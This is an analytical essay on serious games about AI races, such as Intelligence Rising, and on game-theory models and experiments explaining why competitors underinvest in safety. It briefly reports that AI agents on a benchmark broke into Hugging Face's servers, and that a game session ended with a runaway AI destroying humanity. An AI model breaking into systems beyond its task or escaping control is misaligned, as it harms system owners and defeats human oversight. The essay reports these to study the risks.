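# Serious games that teach decision-makers about AI races

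## What a serious game is and when it suits a question about AI

A serious game is a game that people play for training, teaching or analysis more than for entertainment. Armies, companies and universities have long used such games, and since 2017 a small group of researchers has applied the method to competition over very powerful AI. In their best-known game, Intelligence Rising, teams run governments and technology companies that are trying to build advanced AI before their rivals do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the Day After AGI exercises of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a person. The AI Futures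 Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise in which players act as governments, AI companies and other interested parties, and one player acts as the AI systems.

In one turn of the game Intelligence Rising, which represents two years, four teams play as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. The Tencent team assigns its researchers to build and deploy radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It keeps the project secret from everyone except the facilitator, who runs the session. In the same turn, the US government team, with help from Microsoft, orders a cyber operation against the project. Each team commits to its orders without seeing the others', and the facilitator then works out what happens. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*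 (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) uses this clash to illustrate a pattern from 43 sessions in which, once research goes secret, a team's chance of winning often depends on how well it can hack or keep hackers out.

### Telling the types of game apart

"Serious game" is the broadest term in use. A RAND leaflet describes such a game as one in which several independent decision-makers compete to achieve goals and the results have no direct effect on the real world. It lists uses including urban planning, drug policy and disaster response.

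A wargame is a game of conflict or competition between teams whose decisions change what happens next. It need not involve a war. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) defines the term more broadly, as any reality-based decision-making game with at least one human player, including exercises with no opponent. Other specialists also use it this broadly. The narrower definition is more useful for AI races because the problems in a race come from having a rival.

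A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session lasting several hours in which people play roles in an unfolding scenario and decide what to do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place it between the decision game, an hour or two of questions about a written prompt, and the full-scale wargame, which can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Intelligence Rising has the format of a tabletop exercise, lasting four to five hours according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, but it is also a wargame because its teams compete.

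"Matrix game" refers to a way of deciding what a player's action achieves. In the version that Hogan and Brennen describe, someone lists reasons the action would succeed and reasons it would fail, and the ruling rests on those arguments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead describe a grid that scores an action by the resources behind it. Both differ from the payoff matrices of game theory.

Scenario planning has no moves. Analysts write several plausible futures, and decision-makers ask how their plans would fare in each.

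These labels overlap, and organisers use them loosely, so it helps to ask whether the players' choices change an exercise's outcome, whether opponents respond, and whether the exercise teaches the players or produces data for someone else.

| Type | Do choices change what happens next? | Do opponents respond? | Lesson or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | No, analysts write the futures beforehand | No | Strictly neither: the product is a plan that holds up in several futures |
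| Tabletop exercise | Sometimes | Only where rival teams take part | Either, often a lesson |
| Matrix game | Yes | Yes, if the players are live | Either |
| Wargame | Yes | Yes | Either |

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a scenario called Two Moonshots covers six runs. Participants first learned that China had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American AI company had asked for government support after passing what it regarded as the AGI threshold. The designers supplied that second development, and no team played China. This makes the runs easier to compare, because many groups face the same crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) also used one scenario, about an AI-generated virus, for ten exercises with 119 participants in total.

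The exercise in *Thumb on the scale* (2026) looks much more like a contest, but the paper classes it as a test bed for adjudication (deciding what players' actions achieve), not as a wargame in the professional sense. This is because every role's submissions follow a fixed script and no player reacts to a ruling. The exercise has seven roles, including an AI lab, a regulator and a team of investigators, and six one-month turns. It concerns the July 2026 incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face.

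The opposite mismatch occurs in government. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, recalls a classified process that began in 2022 to prepare for AGI. It was called scenario planning, but officials in the White House Situation Room worked through American and Chinese actions by, in Sullivan's words, "playing them against each other", as in a wargame.

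### Games for research and games for teaching

How much to trust a game's results depends most on whether the game produces a lesson or data. In a 2020 dissertation, Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorted the games that inform policy into four kinds. Hogan and Brennen explain that she sorted them by whether the game is meant to understand a problem or to address it, and by whether research on the problem is young or mature.

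A system exploration game draws out experts' mental models of a problem that nobody yet understands well. For example, organisers could ask chip engineers and diplomats to play out an AI race and watch which causes and effects they take for granted. In an alternative conditions game, organisers change the circumstances and compare the decisions. They might run the same race once with public research and once with secret research. An innovation game is for finding options that break with the status quo, such as a new way for two countries to check each other's data centres. In an evaluation game, organisers judge what participants do against a standard fixed in advance. They might test whether a team acting under a draft treaty reports a dangerous experiment.

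All four kinds collect data, so a teaching game falls outside the scheme. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place Intelligence Rising there because its objective is to teach, but they also look for patterns in how people have played it, as the organisers of a system exploration game would. Those patterns call for caution, because the designers of a teaching game can tilt its world to make a point. TIME watched a session in Paris and reported that the rules include the view that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The session ended with a runaway AI wiping out humanity. An observer can learn very little from that ending about how likely such an event is, but may still learn something about why 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, given those rules, kept choosing to race.

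Professional wargamers make much the same distinction. The Hoover Institution holds that wargames can show how and why a particular outcome came about, but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a War on the Rocks article advising officials, offers the rule of thumb that anyone who wants a numerical answer should use another method.

Teaching games can teach too little or leave players with false beliefs. In an essay on military education, Bartels starts with "mini-games" of 10 to 15 minutes, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The instructor controls everything in these games, and students learn little beyond the intended concept. Longer role-playing games let participants learn from one another, which suits experienced people from different fields. However, the instructor can no longer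 check everything they tell each other, and players can become firmly convinced of something false. Structured games teach how a system works through their rules, so students learn the wrong system if the rules model it badly. Intelligence Rising combines open role-play with a fixed technology tree (a chart in which earlier technologies unlock later ones), so a player could pick up an error from a confident teammate or from the chart. The debrief, the discussion after play, is therefore especially important in games of this sort.

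### From Kriegsspiel to the boardroom

The method began in Prussia with Kriegsspiel, a game for teaching officers strategy without casualties. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, date its invention to the late eighteenth century, while Military Strategy Magazine dates it to the nineteenth. In the late 1800s the British writer Spenser Wilkinson championed wargames for his country's army. Between the world wars the US Naval War College played games that, by advocates' accounts, shaped the tactics of the Pacific campaign, though Bartels points out that the new ideas came from years of repeated and varied games rather than any one session. In the 1950s two divisions of RAND built competing versions of a Cold War game. The mathematicians' version had fixed rules, while the social scientists' version allowed open-ended moves and gave rise to open-ended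 political-military games. Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in business by coming through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Business wargames, in which teams play rival firms competing for market share, have spread in the past two decades. Avin and colleagues found no earlier use of role-play to study the future of AI when they surveyed the field in 2020.

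### When role-play suits a problem

A role-play takes half a day of busy people's time and produces no numerical result, so there should be a reason to choose it over a report or a model. Avin and colleagues take their reasons from Edward Parson and J. Scott Armstrong. Parson argued in 1996 that role-play suits problems that are important enough to justify the expense and too complex for standard decision procedures, and he set three conditions. Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, added two more in 2001.

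Parson's first condition is that the key outcomes must depend on the decisions of several agents at once. AI competition clearly meets it. In the Paris session, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the most advanced chip plants. One analyst could have written down that link, but would find it much harder to follow a chain of such reactions alone. Avin and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that experts and novices alike did badly at forecasting the decisions of parties to a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. People who took on the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real decisions. Those forecasts could be checked against what happened, whereas a race to RTAI has no outcome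 yet. The finding is therefore a good reason to use role-play to think about rivals, but not to treat the ending of an AI game as a forecast.

For a game to suit a question, the options must also be ambiguous or poorly known. Nobody has a settled list of what a government can do about a company that is close to RTAI. In Avin and colleagues' early sessions, players tried taxing technology companies and breaking them up, luring researchers abroad, stealing designs and interfering with the supply of specialised hardware. The classic argument for using games here comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however rigorous or imaginative they are. In a game, an opponent may well do one of those things.

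Parson's remaining condition is that many complex organisations may have to work together. AI races meet this condition. Sullivan's process alone involved the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, plus two White House and intelligence offices, all within one country's executive branch. The usual four-team game meets the condition only in part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues justify the small cast by reporting that, in early trials, actors without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had few moves and rarely changed the result. They also concede that small start-ups, which appear in the game only as outside shocks, were producing the most innovative AI. A four-team game is therefore better at showing how rivals provoke each other than how hard it is to get dozens of agencies and firms to carry out an agreement.

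Armstrong's first added condition is that people must expect large changes. When change is small, forecasters can extrapolate from the past and don't need a game. In 2020 this was the condition most open to doubt. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about when transformative AI would come, and they had deliberately made progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. By 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported, with some chagrin, that the faster timeline had proved surprisingly accurate.

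Finally, Armstrong asks for conflict between the decision-makers. Avin and colleagues value conflict because it leads players to think of things they otherwise wouldn't, including improbable and damaging events that ordinary forecasts miss. There is plenty of conflict between the United States and China, and between companies competing for the same researchers and customers. But the conflict is only partial, because an unsafe RTAI system could ruin the team that built it along with everyone else. A game on this subject therefore has to let the teams lose together as well as beat one another. The online version of Intelligence Rising does this with victory conditions for each team and loss conditions that all of them share.

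## Why competitors in a race spend too little on safety

Every team in an AI race has a reason to be careful, because they could all lose together. The workshops exist largely to show that a team can understand this danger, wish that everyone would slow down, and still cut its own safety work. When teams do this, the result is safety underinvestment, meaning that competitors spend less on safety than they would if they could bind one another to the same level.

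*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two pressures that lead competitors to spend too little on safety. The first is the contest itself, since a developer that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. The second is an externality, since a developer that speeds up adds to a risk that everyone bears but counts only the part that falls on itself. With three equal companies, each counts a third of the loss that its own speed inflicts on the group, and none of the loss to people outside the group.

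In Gan's baseline scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are an illustration of how wide the gap could be, not a forecast.

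### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal version of the argument. In its model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

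A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so skill decides most races when μ is large, and corner-cutting decides most when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes its AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number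 exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety.

Even though every team regards a disaster as the worst possible outcome, two teams with μ = 1 and maximum enmity each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger, because neither then gains enough from winning to justify any risk.

The result about information is less intuitive. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

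| Enmity and μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Without that information a team chooses a single level of caution, but learning that it is weak gives it a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up, so close races are dangerous. The second row shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters more than skill.

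Adding teams to a race raises the danger when teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, or when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger if capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Each team in this model makes one choice and can't react to the other teams' choices, which rules out threats, promises and retaliation. The information teams get is about capability, so no team learns how careful its rivals are being.

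### Choosing again every round

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competitors that react to each other. Two developers choose between safe and unsafe development in each of many rounds. Safe development has a cost and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development has no cost and moves at a higher speed, v. Each round brings a small benefit, and the developer that finishes first wins a large prize. A developer that always chooses unsafe development loses everything with probability p, and one that chooses it half the time loses everything with probability p/2.

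Han and colleagues then simulate a population in which players tend to imitate those who earn more. Some players always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and copy their opponent's last move. When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and two thresholds are enough to describe the results.

Two unsafe players earn v times as much per round as two safe ones because they reach the prize sooner, but they lose it with probability p. Both players are therefore better off being safe when p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 0.33 at v = 1.5. But an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of splitting it. Against one safe and one unsafe opponent, an unsafe player collects one and a half prizes in total, while a safe player collects half a prize. This triples the advantage that unsafe play gets from speed, so safety spreads through the population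 only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78 at the same v.

When the probability that unsafe play causes a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78, both players would be better off playing safe, yet unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps only there. At higher probabilities, fear of a setback keeps players careful without regulation, while at lower ones they do better by taking the risk. With five developers instead of two, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who plays unsafe and wins.

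If the race is long and the prize very distant, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and the chance of getting caught taking risks matters more than speed. Careful play then spreads even where the players would earn more by taking risks.

"Better off" in this model refers to the racers' own average earnings. A 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable at v = 1.5 because the average excludes everyone outside the race. Han and colleagues test a version in which an unsafe player's disaster also destroys its safe opponent's earnings. The thresholds for a short race don't change, because a safe player who is losing has almost no earnings to lose. This version still leaves out the public's losses, which are the main reason to worry about an AI race.

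### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the relevant kind of coordination problem, each player wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable once the players reach them.

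Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem affects what a government should do. Trust alone can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that fully trusts its rival to be careful still gains by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing. In a coordination problem, it may be enough for each side to check that the other is holding back.

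*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

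Accelerating against a careful rival is thus worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prize and costs c in added danger. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they have a coordination problem. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that the gain is 16. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Paces chosen | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
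| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival doesn't | 66 | 46 |
| It keeps to the baseline, the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the danger penalty c is 10, a country with a careful rival does better by accelerating than by staying careful (66 against 60). When c is 30, it does worse (46 against 60). In both cases, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. This follows from the assumption that the full penalty applies as soon as one country accelerates, so the second country adds no danger by joining in.

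Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those that could change the result. Suppose the first country to accelerate adds a cost of 10 and the second adds another 20. A country whose rival is accelerating now gets 34 by holding back and 30 by accelerating too. Each country would accelerate only if the other didn't, which game theorists call a game of chicken.

The two countries in the model also agree about the size of the danger. If one government thinks the danger is small and the other thinks it is large, the first will race regardless, and the second will race in response even though it would have preferred that both hold back.

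Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger is large enough to make the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, their term for the coordination case. They start from the beliefs that lead people to favour racing, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose because it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. The argument is strong as advice to a government that accepts all of this, but it works as a prediction only if both governments accept it and each knows that the other does.

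Repetition might help competitors cooperate, but the RAND models give different results. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and AI brings smaller returns until it does. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round, because the countries then have more to lose from a breakdown. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. There, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make matters worse, and only the accumulated risk of misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

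In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar division in a race without a finishing line. Two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and both risk ruin whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium; at intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are; and at high levels, only restraint is. Patience and faster safety progress also favour restraint. In this model, self-interest alone can lead firms either to race or to hold back, depending on how dangerous they believe the technology is.

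### What people did in an idealised race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to play rival companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Safe development moved a player's company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. From round five on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds, not the ten stated in the instructions. The company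 that was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Only companies that won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A winner who had always played unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The expected earnings calculated here are for players who never change their strategy, and they match the figures in the paper's supplement. Two players who are always safe each get half the prize and nine rounds at 1 unit, or 59. Two who are always unsafe each get half the prize and nine rounds at 2 units, or 68, and keep it with probability 1 − p, where p is the maximum risk. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets the whole prize and nine rounds at 2.4 units, for expected earnings of 121.6(1 − p). The safe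 opponent gets nine rounds at 0.6, or 5.4, and bears no risk.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When p is 10%, playing unsafe earns more against both safe and unsafe opponents. Two unsafe players also earn slightly more than two safe ones, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs form one only when p is between about 13% and 52%, and none of the three groups fell in that range.

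At 60%, mutual safety is stable because a player facing a safe opponent gets 59 by staying safe and 48.6 by switching. But against an unsafe opponent, a player gets 5.4 by staying safe and 27.2 by switching. Playing safe is therefore worthwhile only for someone at least 68% sure that the other player will do the same, so mild distrust is enough to end cooperation.

Always playing safe is even less stable if players can vary their moves. In a race of exactly nine rounds against someone who always plays safe, a player who chooses unsafe once and safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60%, that single unsafe move carries a 6.7% chance of a setback, and the expected payoff is about 103, compared with 59 for always playing safe. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing safe is never an equilibrium when players can also use strategies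 that copy the opponent's last move. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among their four strategies is to start safe and then copy.

### How far the results support the theory

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

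Players' behaviour hardly changed between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, even though the payoffs gave them much more reason to be careful at 90%. When the maximum risk is 60%, a player choosing between always safe and always unsafe needs about 68% confidence in the other player for safety to be worthwhile. At 90%, the player needs only about 3%. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, after seeing that people were not playing as the original model predicted, and unsafe choices rose to 64% in that group.

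The findings that support the usual account of races come from exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han did after their registered predictions had failed. Across 2,888 decisions, people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regressions, players whose own last move had been safe had a little under twice the odds of playing unsafe after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. The link was weaker in the model registered in advance, which allows for some pairs playing less safely than others throughout, and it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

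The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. After playing unsafe themselves, players in the lead were slightly more likely than those behind to do so again. Because playing unsafe also helps people get ahead, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to the race or acting out of habit. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these are associations and don't establish causes.

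Using language models in place of people wouldn't settle the question. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. Models could recite the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected earnings, and describing the game differently could change their choices.

A larger difference between the experiment and the argument about AI is that a setback in the game hurts only the company that suffers it, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt those who had stayed behind. Because the loser of the game is safe, a company can do better when the risk is high by staying slightly behind and letting the other company take the gamble.

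Suppose instead that a setback to either company wiped out both players' earnings. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players would expect about 55 each, because they keep their earnings only if both avoid a setback. Two safe players would get 59 each, but playing unsafe against a safe opponent would still bring 109.4, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a maximum risk of 60%, shared harm makes cooperation somewhat easier to sustain. Two unsafe players would expect only about 11 each, so a player needs just 46% confidence that the other will play safe before playing safe too, down from 68% without shared harm. Nobody has yet reported how people behave in this version, which is the one that resembles the argument about AI.

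### Is there one prize?

In most of these models, whoever arrives first wins a prize. Gan calculates that removing the contest for the prize before removing the externality closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. That figure assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed; with a 25% chance, it falls to 69%. Both figures depend partly on how Gan built the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, found that impatience and the externality could not explain that much, and set the strength of the contest to account for the rest.

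The prize may be smaller or more divided than that. Abraham and colleagues note that a country could gain by coming second and learning from the leader, and that China may care more about putting AI to wide use than about building the most advanced models. Gan also considers an extreme case in which every company publishes its research findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and keep much to themselves, so this case is more a test of the theory than a plan, but it shows that the pressure to race comes largely from the hope of keeping a lead.

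Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms keep racing when the market is above a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Does safety slow a developer down?

A race harms safety work mainly because careful work takes time. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a fixed stock of resources to divide between speed and safety, and Gan has safety research, capability research and customer services compete for the same chips. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a company could take the chips for safety from customer services without slowing its research. In Gan's model, requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. Most of the benefit of a common rule comes from the extra months before the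 most dangerous systems arrive, which give safety knowledge time to build up.

Some safety work helps a company compete. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier of a language model and several firms that build products on it. In the model, competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little because others get part of the benefit. The harms include toxic output and misinformation, which customers can notice and hold against a product. Customers do not reward protection against losing control of a future system in the same way. The argument that companies underinvest in safety is therefore much stronger for rare catastrophes than for everyday faults, and stronger for companies that train the underlying models than for those that build products on them.

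### Can rivals see each other's choices?

Players in the experiment saw their opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. AI companies see the products their rivals release, but often not the more capable systems those rivals use internally. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay in observing rivals' progress to their model and find that restraint becomes harder to sustain. A firm that breaks a truce can build a longer lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

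This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger. The difference is in what a team can do with that knowledge. If teams choose only once, a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, can only respond by taking more risk. If they choose repeatedly, a team can also respond to a rival's restraint by holding back itself.

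In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. Their support is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem, because competitors in both prefer mutual restraint to a race. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would still speed up when certain that the others had slowed down.

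On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on speed and no penalties, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by going faster. Audits that disclosed how far unreleased models had advanced would make an agreement to slow down easier to keep. Without one, a company could learn from the same disclosures how close its rivals were, which would give it a reason to hurry.

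## What the workshops aim to change in decision-makers

CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Shahar Avin conceived the game, lists three aims for the sessions, which last about four hours. The first is to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams in governments and companies and to students of AI governance. The second is to teach the same people the main lessons of research on AI governance. The third is to study how they think about hostile moves by rivals, early choices that limit later ones, and the medium-term future of AI.

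CSER defines the change that RTAI brings as practically irreversible. Simply telling people to expect such a change may not work. Avin and colleagues cite H. A. DeWeerd, who found in 1974 that readers tended to reject any prediction that differed from their own, though they would accept the same event once it had happened. A player who has spent an afternoon governing a country through the change may find the prediction harder to dismiss.

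As for the lessons, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list five things that they think decision-makers need to hear:

- AI poses risks to society that range from disinformation to human extinction.
- It can destabilise societies well before RTAI arrives.
- A few companies and states hold most of the power to steer it.
- Governments will keep reacting to the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace or invest in looking ahead.
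- Cooperation is hard, because the possible rewards tempt every powerful actor to treat AI as a race.

Only the last of these five is about the incentive to underinvest in safety. A player could learn the other four and still not understand why a team that fears a disaster would cut its own safety work.

The research aim conflicts somewhat with the teaching aims, because a session that is changing players' views is a poor way to record them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players usually began by worrying about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms and moved on to catastrophic risks in later turns. They take this as a sign that the game broadens people's view of the risks. Players may also simply be reacting to the more dangerous technology that the game introduces as it goes on.

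### Five possible targets

"Changing decision-makers" could mean at least five things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Target | What a change might look like in an official |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can explain why two companies that both fear a disaster may both cut safety work |
| Risk perception | Thinks an AI catastrophe is likelier than before |
| Understanding of rivals | Predicts more accurately how Beijing would respond to a chip ban |
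| Planning skill | Writes policies that still work if AI advances faster than expected |
| Later conduct | Backs a shared limit on development that they would otherwise have opposed |

A player who sees a runaway AI end the game may leave frightened without knowing why the teams raced. Another may understand rivals much better and use that to beat them.

CSER's teaching aims to change players' perception of risk and their knowledge. The facilitators also think players came to appreciate other actors' motives and constraints, and became humbler about plans that other people could disrupt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these as impressions from talking to players during and just after games.

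The organisers clearly hope to change how players act after the workshop, though none of them lists this as an aim. In the slides that introduce the game, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, they tell players that it will show them the decisions that lie ahead "to enable you to pre-empt problems that may arise". Avin and colleagues similarly hope that people will learn from simulated mistakes instead of real ones.

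### The argument for the workshops

For a game about AI races to improve later decisions by teaching the incentive, five premises have to hold:

1. Decision-makers do not yet grasp the incentive to underinvest in safety.
2. Playing a game conveys it better than reading or hearing about it.
3. The incentive in the game matches the one in real AI development.
4. The lesson lasts and transfers to real decisions.
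5. People who have learned the lesson can act on it.

Premise 3 depends on which teams are in the game and how the facilitator rules on their actions. Premise 4 depends on measurements made after the session. If premise 3 is false, an engaging game does more harm than a dull one, because players will remember the wrong lesson. Some evidence already exists on the other three.

### Do decision-makers already understand the race?

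Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend something close to premise 1. They observe a growing consensus that AI systems need to be aligned with human values before anyone deploys RTAI, but note that some governments and developers are still not acting accordingly. They conclude that governments need to be made aware of how serious the problem is.

Inaction is weak evidence that decision-makers don't understand the danger, because one would also expect it from people who understand the danger but are caught in a race. The racers in the formal models know all the payoffs and still underinvest.

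Premise 1 looks false for the heads of the AI companies. The rival chief executives who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown evidently knew about the problem. Many Intelligence Rising players also know a good deal about it. At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. According to the game's introductory slides, players were chosen for their background in developing or regulating AI.

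Premise 1 is more plausible for officials who came to AI from other fields. In the games, some players on government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were pursuing RTAI. Most players also showed little awareness that their early policies would limit their later options. But players with these gaps in attention and planning could still understand the incentive to race. Testing the premise properly would require asking officials, before any game, why a company that fears a disaster might still cut its safety work.

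### What role-play adds to thinking alone

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from forecasting experiments by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. In Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), participants tried to predict how six real conflicts had ended. One was a pay dispute between a group of nurses and their managers, who had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors a much larger rise.

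Some participants read about a conflict and picked the most likely outcome from a list, and game theorists did the same by email. Others, mostly students, were each given one role and read the description in character. For the nurses' dispute, groups of five played two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. They negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and Green counted the group's decision as its forecast. Of the 22 groups, 18 reached the same outcome as the real negotiators.

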